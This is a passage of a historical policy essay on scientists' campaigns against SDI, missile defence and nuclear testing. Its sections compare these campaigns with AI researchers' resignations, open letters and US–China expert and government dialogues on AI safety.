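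The scientists were mainly trying to withhold their endorsement. This partly answers the replaceability problem, because a less eminent researcher could do a Nobel laureate's laboratory work but would impress Congress less.

The pledge spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that by October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics professors signed. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Growth then slowed. Science for the People counted just over 7,000 American signers in early 1988, along with about 5,000 abroad, more than half of them in Japan.

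Support was weaker among people closer to the work. Engineers at Illinois were less willing to sign than physicists, and the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had some interest in SDI contracts. Staff at government and industrial laboratories mostly could not sign even if they agreed, because they had little control over who funded them. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, the pledge would have meant promising to resign for some of them. About a dozen scientists instead wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) for these staff, asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,000 people from over 130 laboratories signed it.

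#### Did the boycott slow the research?

The Pentagon replied that it had plenty of applicants. A spokesman said the university office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. If so, 2,700 applicants could have withdrawn and the office could still have awarded every grant. Ionson added that most signers worked in fields that had little to do with SDI. Gronlund herself conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it."

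University funding figures support the Pentagon's position. Measured in 1982 dollars, SDI funding for academic institutions rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, the main year of the boycott. It fell to $101.3 million in 1987, still about four times its level when the campaign began.

The number of proposals is little evidence of their quality, and the boycott may have kept some of the best potential researchers out of the programme. Science for the People reports that Ionson dismissed this worry, saying that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, said in 1985 that only "a few diehards" opposed it. A year later he admitted that the signature drive was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. He was referring to support for SDI, though, and nobody seems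 to have measured how much skill the programme lost.

Some scientists gave up work they were already doing, rather than a grant they might never have sought. Harrison Barrett, an Arizona physicist, left optical computing after 20 years because of the military's interest in it and concentrated on medical imaging. David Parnas, a computer scientist with experience of weapons software, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He argued that nobody could make the system trustworthy. Parnas accepted that his resignation alone would not stop SDI, but said there would be no programme if everyone who shared his judgment refused to work on it. Outsiders could also learn more from his resignation than from a physicist's signature, because he had seen the programme from inside and knew the kind of software it needed.

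#### Did it change Congress?

Congress gave SDI much less than Reagan wanted, and organizers claimed some of the credit, but the timing makes this hard to establish. Before the pledge spread beyond its first campuses, a House subcommittee had already proposed cutting the fiscal 1986 request from $3.7 billion to $2.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in ‘Star War’ Funds Request*. Congress then authorized $2.75 billion, or 74% of the request. The following year it authorized $3.5 billion of the $4.8 billion requested, or 73%, according to Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. For fiscal 1989 negotiators agreed on $3.73 billion of the $4.5 billion requested, or 83%. Congress cut the requests roughly as much before the boycott as after it. Spending still rose, though Congress held the increase in that last budget to 3%.

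Members of Congress had other reasons for the cuts. When the House voted by 239 to 176 in August 1986 to hold SDI to $3.1 billion, the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Cut ‘Star Wars’ Funds* (1986) cited a desire to reduce the deficit and support arms control. Senators who backed a smaller cut that summer mentioned tight budgets and growing doubts about whether the system could work. Critical reports from the American Physical Society and from SDI's own researchers added to those doubts, and the boycott may have too. A Senate aide told Science for the People that scientists who refused to work on SDI and scientists who worked on it but expressed concern had together given Congress a sense that the programme was "oversold". Another aide could not say how much of the change was due to the boycott. This is fair evidence that the pledge helped the programme's opponents, although it comes from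 a magazine that supported them.

There is less evidence that the public listened. In January 1985, 62% of Americans thought SDI, or "Star Wars", could work, and 58% still thought so that November. Physicists were far more doubtful. In a survey for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, 54% of physicists called it a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it.

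Some people who shared the boycott's aims also criticized it. Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned that pressure from colleagues would bring political judgments into decisions about research. The concern was reasonable in departments where senior professors who had signed the pledge also judged their junior colleagues' work. The government applied pressure too. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told senators that he did not much want to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

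### Resignations and letters at AI companies

In 2026 some AI researchers resigned publicly over safety, and employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A resignation withdraws one person's labour and can attract a lot of attention. A letter from people who stay in their jobs is more like the laboratory scientists' letter of 1986 than the SDI pledge, because it withdraws no labour. It may still help executives or legislators who want to slow down.

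The SDI pledge would be hard for these employees to copy. A professor could refuse SDI funding and keep teaching, but a researcher at a company that exists to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) usually has to quit to stop contributing. Students and academics could follow the pledge more closely by promising not to apply for jobs at such companies or accept their grants.

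AI employees have much more money at stake than the physicists did. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic's founders and employees together held $433 billion after the company's first day of public trading. People with shares they cannot yet sell lose a lot of money by leaving, which makes their resignations more convincing. Those who have already sold their shares can afford to leave. The same wealth helps a company recruit replacements, and if AI systems do more of the research themselves, staff will lose bargaining power.

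Two earlier episodes show what AI workers can achieve by acting together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. The employees had an offer of jobs at Microsoft, and OpenAI could not have replaced so many people in time. But they were defending their company's leadership rather than trying to restrain its technology, and a safety campaign would be unlikely to win such broad support.

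Those who stay argue that their replacements would probably care less about safety. They can also test models, warn managers and notice dangers that outsiders would miss, and they may keep enough standing to advise governments later. Bethe's career gives some support to this last point, since he became an influential government adviser on a nuclear test ban in the late 1950s. But his return to Los Alamos also gave the hydrogen bomb programme one of the world's best theorists, and there is little sign that his presence slowed it. For an AI researcher, the case for staying depends on whether the work mainly makes systems safer or more capable, and on whether managers have ever changed a decision because staff objected.

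## Arms control experts and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Hans Bethe's return to Los Alamos did little to restrain the hydrogen bomb, but he and other scientists with government experience had more success against missile defence. From the late 1950s they told officials in Washington, and later Soviet colleagues, that ABM systems would make both countries less safe. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that allowed each of them only a token defence. The treaty is the strongest example in nuclear history of experts changing policy by persuading insiders, because it rested on the idea that a country could be safer if it left its own cities undefended, which few voters or politicians would have reached on their own.

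### Why experts thought missile defence dangerous

Many experts thought that an attacker could always add warheads for less than a defender would have to spend to stop them. Suppose the attacker adds 100 warheads at a cost of 1 unit each. The defender plans to fire two interceptors at each warhead, in case one misses, so it needs 200 more. If an interceptor costs 1.5 units, the defender has to spend 300 units to counter warheads that cost the attacker 100. Interceptors would have to cost less than half a unit each for the defender to spend less than the attacker.

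Decoys make the defender's position worse. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of the 100 warheads travels with one convincing balloon that costs 0.1 units, the attacker spends 110 units. The defender needs 400 interceptors, two for each warhead or balloon, and spends 600 units. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why experts expected each new defence to lead the other side to build more missiles.

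The experts also feared that a defence too weak to stop a full attack could make a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 100. If one side fires everything, 900 warheads get through and may destroy 900 of the victim's warheads on the ground. The victim then has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the attacker's interceptors might stop them all. In a crisis, leaders on both sides could work this out, and each would have a reason to fire first.

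Some strategists disagreed. In 1969, Albert Wohlstetter, who had made his name at RAND, supported placing interceptors around missile silos rather than cities. This would protect a country's ability to retaliate and could make a first strike less attractive. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute thought it perverse for a government to prefer a vulnerable population to a defended one.

### How the idea reached the White House

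Strategists at RAND, Harvard and MIT worked out the theory of arms control. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter argued that an arsenal deters an enemy only if enough of it would survive a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin concluded in a 1961 book that two enemies could both gain by avoiding weapons that reward whoever strikes first.

Many of these strategists soon held government posts. In the slides for *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) lists Schelling, Halperin, Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner among the participants in a Harvard-MIT arms control seminar around 1960. By early 1961 Bundy was Kennedy's national security adviser and Wiesner his science adviser. Halperin later worked at the Pentagon, and Kissinger helped negotiate the ABM Treaty for Nixon.

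In his 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler describes the arms control experts as an "epistemic community", an expert network whose members share beliefs about causes and remedies and carry them into government. He explains that politicians listened to them because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so no general could claim to know from experience how one would go. Leaders' expectations therefore depended on theories and models that the experts had developed.

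Physicists on the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, doubted that the army's first ABM system, Nike-Zeus, could tell warheads from decoys. Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy it. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the current and former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work, and they all said no.

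Johnson went ahead with a smaller system anyway. The military chiefs and leading members of Congress wanted one, and an election was approaching. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave a speech that argued at length against a large ABM system and then announced a thin one, Sentinel, to protect cities against China.

After losing the argument in private, some of the advisers took their case to the public. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had also advised the White House, published an article in *Scientific American* on how to defeat an ABM system. An attacker could confuse the radar with balloons and clouds of metal strips, or blind it with a nuclear explosion at high altitude. Senators and local campaigners could now cite two men who had worked on nuclear weapons.

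### How it reached Moscow

A treaty also needed Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow. American scientists made their case mainly through the Pugwash conferences, which first met in Nova Scotia in 1957. The conferences were an early form of Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival states. A smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, repeatedly brought together many of the same people. Foundations paid for much of this work.

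In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that ABM systems would fail against a determined enemy and speed up the arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later helped persuade their government, according to von Hippel in *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection*.

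The change took several years. In June 1967 Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained that if the Soviet Union defended its cities, the United States would add missiles to get through. Kosygin was indignant. He thought defending one's people was moral and wanted to limit offensive weapons instead. A month later the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in favour of the American proposal, but the authorities refused to let him argue for it in the press.

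In June 1968 the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its main terms were:

- Each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.
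- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors.
- Each country would monitor the other with its own satellites and similar equipment, and neither would interfere with the other's.
- Either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

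An ABM system needed large radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph, so neither government had to admit inspectors. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The United States opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months, while the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow.

### How much did the experts contribute?

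Adler argues that the American network created the idea of arms control, which then spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side more closely in *Unarmed forces* (1999), using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. He concludes that international networks of this kind at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. They brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses to American weapons over hard-line ones.

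Evangelista's most direct evidence on the treaty is a draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences from September 1972, which he found in Millionshchikov's papers. It lists the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals. It also explains that experts could discuss the problems at Pugwash and then unofficially inform the responsible government bodies. Millionshchikov was a leading figure in Pugwash, so he had reason to exaggerate its achievements, but he was writing for Soviet colleagues, which makes the document more credible than a speech to foreigners. It does not show what the political leaders were thinking. Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped, according to notes of a conversation with him in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

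Local protest is a rival explanation. In late 1968 the army was choosing Sentinel sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, and suburban residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Scientists from the Argonne laboratory helped organize the opposition around Chicago. Nixon halted the programme in February 1969 and the next month announced a new version, Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos in thinly populated states. That August, a year after comfortably approving money for Sentinel, the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to block Safeguard. The tie defeated the amendment, so the system survived. Outside pressure had therefore removed the planned defence of American cities before the treaty talks began, though the protesters borrowed many of their arguments from scientists.

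Both governments also had practical reasons to stop. Safeguard was expensive, and the Soviet Union had built only about half the launchers it had planned around Moscow. A government gives up little by renouncing a system that does not work, but the experts still deserve some credit because they had shown politicians that the system would not work. Evangelista himself points to other conditions that favoured agreement, including rough equality in nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War.

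Nixon and Kissinger believed they had obtained the treaty by building Safeguard, because the Soviet Union was willing to make concessions to stop it. The timing gives them some support. In June 1968, three days after the Senate voted to fund Sentinel, Moscow announced that it was ready for talks. Three days is too short for the vote to have caused the decision, but Soviet leaders could have expected the vote. If Nixon and Kissinger were right, the experts who opposed Safeguard were weakening their own government's position.

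The experts probably deserve the most credit for the treaty's basic design. Suburban residents mostly wanted the interceptors somewhere else, and Kosygin had wanted at Glassboro to keep Soviet defences and limit offensive missiles. Neither position implies a permanent ban on nationwide missile defence. However, Soviet leaders may have wanted the same ban because they feared that American engineers would win a race in missile defence, without accepting any theory about first strikes. The evidence from the Soviet archives is too thin to rule this out.

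### The failure to stop multiple warheads

The arms control experts failed to restrain multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which enlarged the arsenals of the 1970s more than any other weapon. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, as the experts' theory predicted. It first tested them in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970.

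In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution urging a mutual halt. At SALT the Americans proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow would not accept. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on production that would have allowed testing, but the Americans thought they could not verify it. Neither side seems to have tried hard to reach a compromise. The United States was ahead and did not want to stop, while the Soviet Union wanted to catch up.

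The SALT I freeze on launchers did not cover warheads. A country could replace 1,000 single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying three warheads each, and have 3,000 warheads without breaking the agreement. These multiple-warhead missiles, called MIRVs, also revived the fear of a first strike, because one missile with three warheads might destroy three enemy missiles in their silos, so the side that fired first could gain. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs several years earlier. By then the ABM Treaty had removed the main argument for MIRVs, but both militaries had found other uses for them.

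### Defending the treaty against Star Wars

Reagan's SDI programme directly threatened the treaty, which banned defences in space. Thousands of physicists refused to take SDI money, and a smaller group tried to persuade the Soviet government not to copy the programme or let it stop arms control.

After Reagan's speech, Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had developed powerful lasers, organized a committee of Soviet scientists. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who took part in the events, describe its work in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. Roald Sagdeev led the committee's studies, which advised the Soviet Union to counter an American defence with cheap countermeasures instead of building its own. The committee also wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed missile defence. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial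 arms control advisers*, the committee recalled in its letter that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such systems were futile and counterproductive. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened, and the two groups began exchanging visits.

By late 1986 Gorbachev was refusing deep cuts in offensive weapons unless Reagan agreed to keep SDI within the treaty's limits. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, had told Soviet scientists in April 1985 that disarmament should come first, because Americans would lose interest in SDI if both countries began to disarm. After returning from internal exile in December 1986, Sakharov similarly argued that SDI would never have much military value and that Gorbachev should go ahead with the reductions. The Soviet leadership adopted this view about two weeks after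 he argued for it publicly, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev and nuclear reductions*.

Supporters of SDI credit the programme instead. Podvig (2013) notes that people have often seen Soviet offers as attempts to trade offensive weapons for SDI, which would mean that SDI gave Reagan leverage. He adds that most indicators suggest SDI did little to strain the Soviet economy. The scientists' advice helps explain why Gorbachev could drop his objection without first getting the concession he had demanded.

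In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty said the new reading was wrong. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and agreed with them, and Congress then refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited. This is a clear, documented case of former insiders helping to win a policy dispute.

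### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The same contacts led to an experiment in verification. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could cheat by exploding bombs in huge caverns to make the seismic signal 300 times weaker. The three physicists call this exaggerated, but no American scientist had been able to take measurements near the Soviet test site.

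In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed at a workshop in Moscow that his organization and the Soviet Academy set up joint monitoring stations. Velikhov obtained government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions stand out more clearly at those frequencies. They put the permanent instruments in holes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. Soviet seismologists visited Nevada two years later.

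The stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record in 1986 because the moratorium was still in force, so the teams used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. But the Soviet government had let foreigners bring instruments into one of its most secret regions, which weakened the argument that it would never accept inspection.

Von Hippel and colleagues report a dramatic effect in the House of Representatives. A congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop worked with Representative Edward Markey on a ban on American tests above one kiloton, which would last as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated. The House passed the ban in August 1986. The Senate did not pass a moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the experiment did not quickly end American testing.

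Velikhov was equally open in a dispute about the ABM Treaty. The United States had complained that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was too far inland. In 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress and a group of American experts to see it. The visitors found that it was an early-warning radar and unsuited to directing a battle, though its location still violated the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down.

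### American withdrawal in 2002

The treaty lasted about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Most arms control experts objected, but the treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice and Bush did not ask Congress for permission. Experts who rely on access to officials have little protection when new officials disagree with them, and few voters were paying attention to arms control after the Cold War.

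The arms race that many experts had predicted did not start immediately. Russia abandoned a treaty against multiple warheads the day after the American withdrawal, but both countries kept reducing their deployed weapons for years. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade defences and called them a response to the American decision, though he may have wanted them anyway. Von Hippel and colleagues note that the Trump administration has now proposed interceptors in orbit, as Reagan did.

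### Expert channels on AI

The nearest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. It brings together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for emergency planning and for ways to verify that developers respect such limits. In other Track II talks, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

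Governments have also held official talks. American and Chinese officials met once on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

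On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

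After the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, held around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the 2024 understanding, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi more generally as saying that AI should stay under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried both accounts. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which military actions count as major.

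Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Press accounts of the summit describe no formal session of the dialogue. However, two months is a short time to judge the dialogue. The Glassboro summit produced no agreement, but the ABM Treaty followed five years later.

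ABM experts could tell each government that missile defence would waste its money even if the other side went ahead. AI experts lack this advantage, because few people in Washington or Beijing believe the same of advanced AI, which both governments expect to bring wealth and military power. AI experts can make a similar argument only about systems that nobody could control, since these would endanger the country that built them. Governments would have to accept that danger before any accident had proved it, much as leaders in the 1960s relied on theories about a war that nobody had fought.

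Verification would also be harder. ControlAI cites SALT as proof that rivals can monitor each other with little need for on-site inspections, and suggests shared technical standards, shared code and outside audits for AI. But auditors need the owner's permission to examine an AI model, while satellites could photograph Soviet radars without Soviet consent.

Evangelista has asked whether scientists' nuclear diplomacy with Moscow could work with Beijing, and most of his doubts also apply to AI. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them unusual access, but he does not know whether Chinese leaders do the same, or whether they could follow scientists' advice if the security establishment objected. Contact between Americans and Chinese is also so common that a meeting of experts is less special than it was in 1964. He also warns that disputes over other subjects can block cooperation. Washington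 tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

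## The campaign against nuclear tests and the 1963 treaty

The experts who opposed missile defence mainly had to convince officials. Between 1954 and 1963, campaigners against nuclear tests reached millions of people who had never followed arms policy, by telling them that the tests were putting radioactive material into their children's milk. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground. Underground testing continued, and much of the public lost interest.

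### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion threw up huge amounts of radioactive coral. People on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, became seriously ill, and the authorities took two days to evacuate them, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

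The US government wanted to say as little as possible about the test. But a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, had been fishing 14 miles outside the danger area marked by the Navy, and ash fell on its 23 crew members. The story came out when the boat reached port two weeks later. One crew member died that September of a liver ailment that radiation may have aggravated. In July an American cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department kept the news even from its own embassy in Tokyo.

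Protests followed in many countries. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, and Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, rejected a halt because the United States might then lose its lead in weapons technology.

### Measuring fallout in children's teeth

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs as if it were calcium. Rain carries it onto pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. The strontium lodges in their growing bones and teeth, and takes almost 30 years to lose half its radioactivity.

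In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring radioactive fallout in baby teeth, which children shed anyway. That December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, began collecting them. Volunteers gave out forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". By 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth. Many members opposed nuclear tests, but the committee never took an official position on them, and the US Public Health Service helped pay for the laboratory, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*.

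A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure accurately, so the researchers grouped the teeth by type, birth date, place and whether the child had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. They crushed each group into powder and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published early results in 1961 in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 had 0.188 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The figure for those born in late 1954 was 0.588, about three times as much.

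Later reports gave much larger increases. Missouri Encyclopedia describes a 1963 announcement of a thirty-fold rise since 1951. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) cites a 1969 paper, published six years after the treaty, that put the rise between 1950 and 1963 births at 20 to 80 times. These multiples show how fast exposure grew from a very low starting point, but not how likely a child was to fall ill, and the survey never followed the children's health. Estimates of the harm still vary widely. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributed 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans to worldwide fallout, while the economist Keith Meyers attributed at least 395,000 deaths to the Nevada tests alone.

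### The protests and the moratorium of 1958–61

In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Two months earlier, SANE had introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement calling on all countries to stop their tests immediately. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE co-founder, wrote it, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. The advertisement called a halt "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control" (Wittner, *Looking Back*). SANE's leaders therefore intended from the start to do more than end fallout.

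The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and a three-power moratorium began that autumn. Missouri Encyclopedia says that the tooth survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's decision, but he announced the decision four months before the survey began.

Government records are better evidence that public opinion mattered. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes Eisenhower complaining at a secret meeting in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Both men worried about opinion abroad, including in allied countries,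 at least as much as opinion at home. They also had military advice that a ban would be safe. A panel under Hans Bethe reported in March 1958 that the United States would be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year.

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. On 1 November 1961, Women Strike for Peace held its first protests. Its organizers claimed that 50,000 women took part, many of them using slogans about clean milk.

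### Why the ban left out underground tests

Aircraft and ground stations can collect debris from an atmospheric explosion after it drifts across a border. An underground test may release none, so other countries have to distinguish its tremor from an earthquake's. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

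American officials soon said that this was too optimistic. New data from Nevada seemed to show that many more earthquakes would look like tests. The air force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

The two governments then argued about how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 visits, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three. If 10 out of 100 unidentified tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have about a 27% chance. If only one of the 100 were a secret test, the chances would fall to 20% and 3%.

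By early 1963 the two sides were close on the number of inspections. Khrushchev was offering two or three, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five or six. But the disagreement was also about espionage. Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In the Senate, conservative Republicans insisted on an inspection system that no one could evade.

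### Kennedy's path to the treaty

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy used Cousins as an unofficial messenger. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December. When Cousins returned in April 1963, Khrushchev was angry because he had persuaded his colleagues to accept inspections and then found that Kennedy wanted more of them. Cousins convinced him that it had been "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people a new start, and Kennedy's speechwriter drew on Cousins's draft. Pietrobon (2016) uses secret White House recordings to argue that historians had overlooked how much Cousins helped the talks.

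In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. The United States had first proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, and Khrushchev accepted one on 2 July. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August.

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. Cousins directed a national committee that campaigned for the treaty, and a St. Louis physician, Eric Reiss, testified about fallout in children. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped start the tooth survey, later said that informed letters from parents had convinced senators. The Joint Chiefs had more power to block the treaty. In return for their support, they demanded "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing and required the government to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved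 the treaty 80 to 19.

### Public pressure or superpower interests?

Wittner argues that the moratorium and the treaty came about "in large part" because of the movement. Some insiders agreed, including Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who reportedly gave the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than to arms controllers in government. His testimony deserves some weight because he was one of those arms controllers.

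The journalist I. F. Stone, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1970, doubted that public opinion alone could have produced the treaty. He thought Khrushchev wanted relief from the cost of the arms race and had chosen better relations with the West over his alliance with China. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He was especially worried about China and hoped a ban would stop or at least isolate its programme. Robert McNamara told senators that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority.

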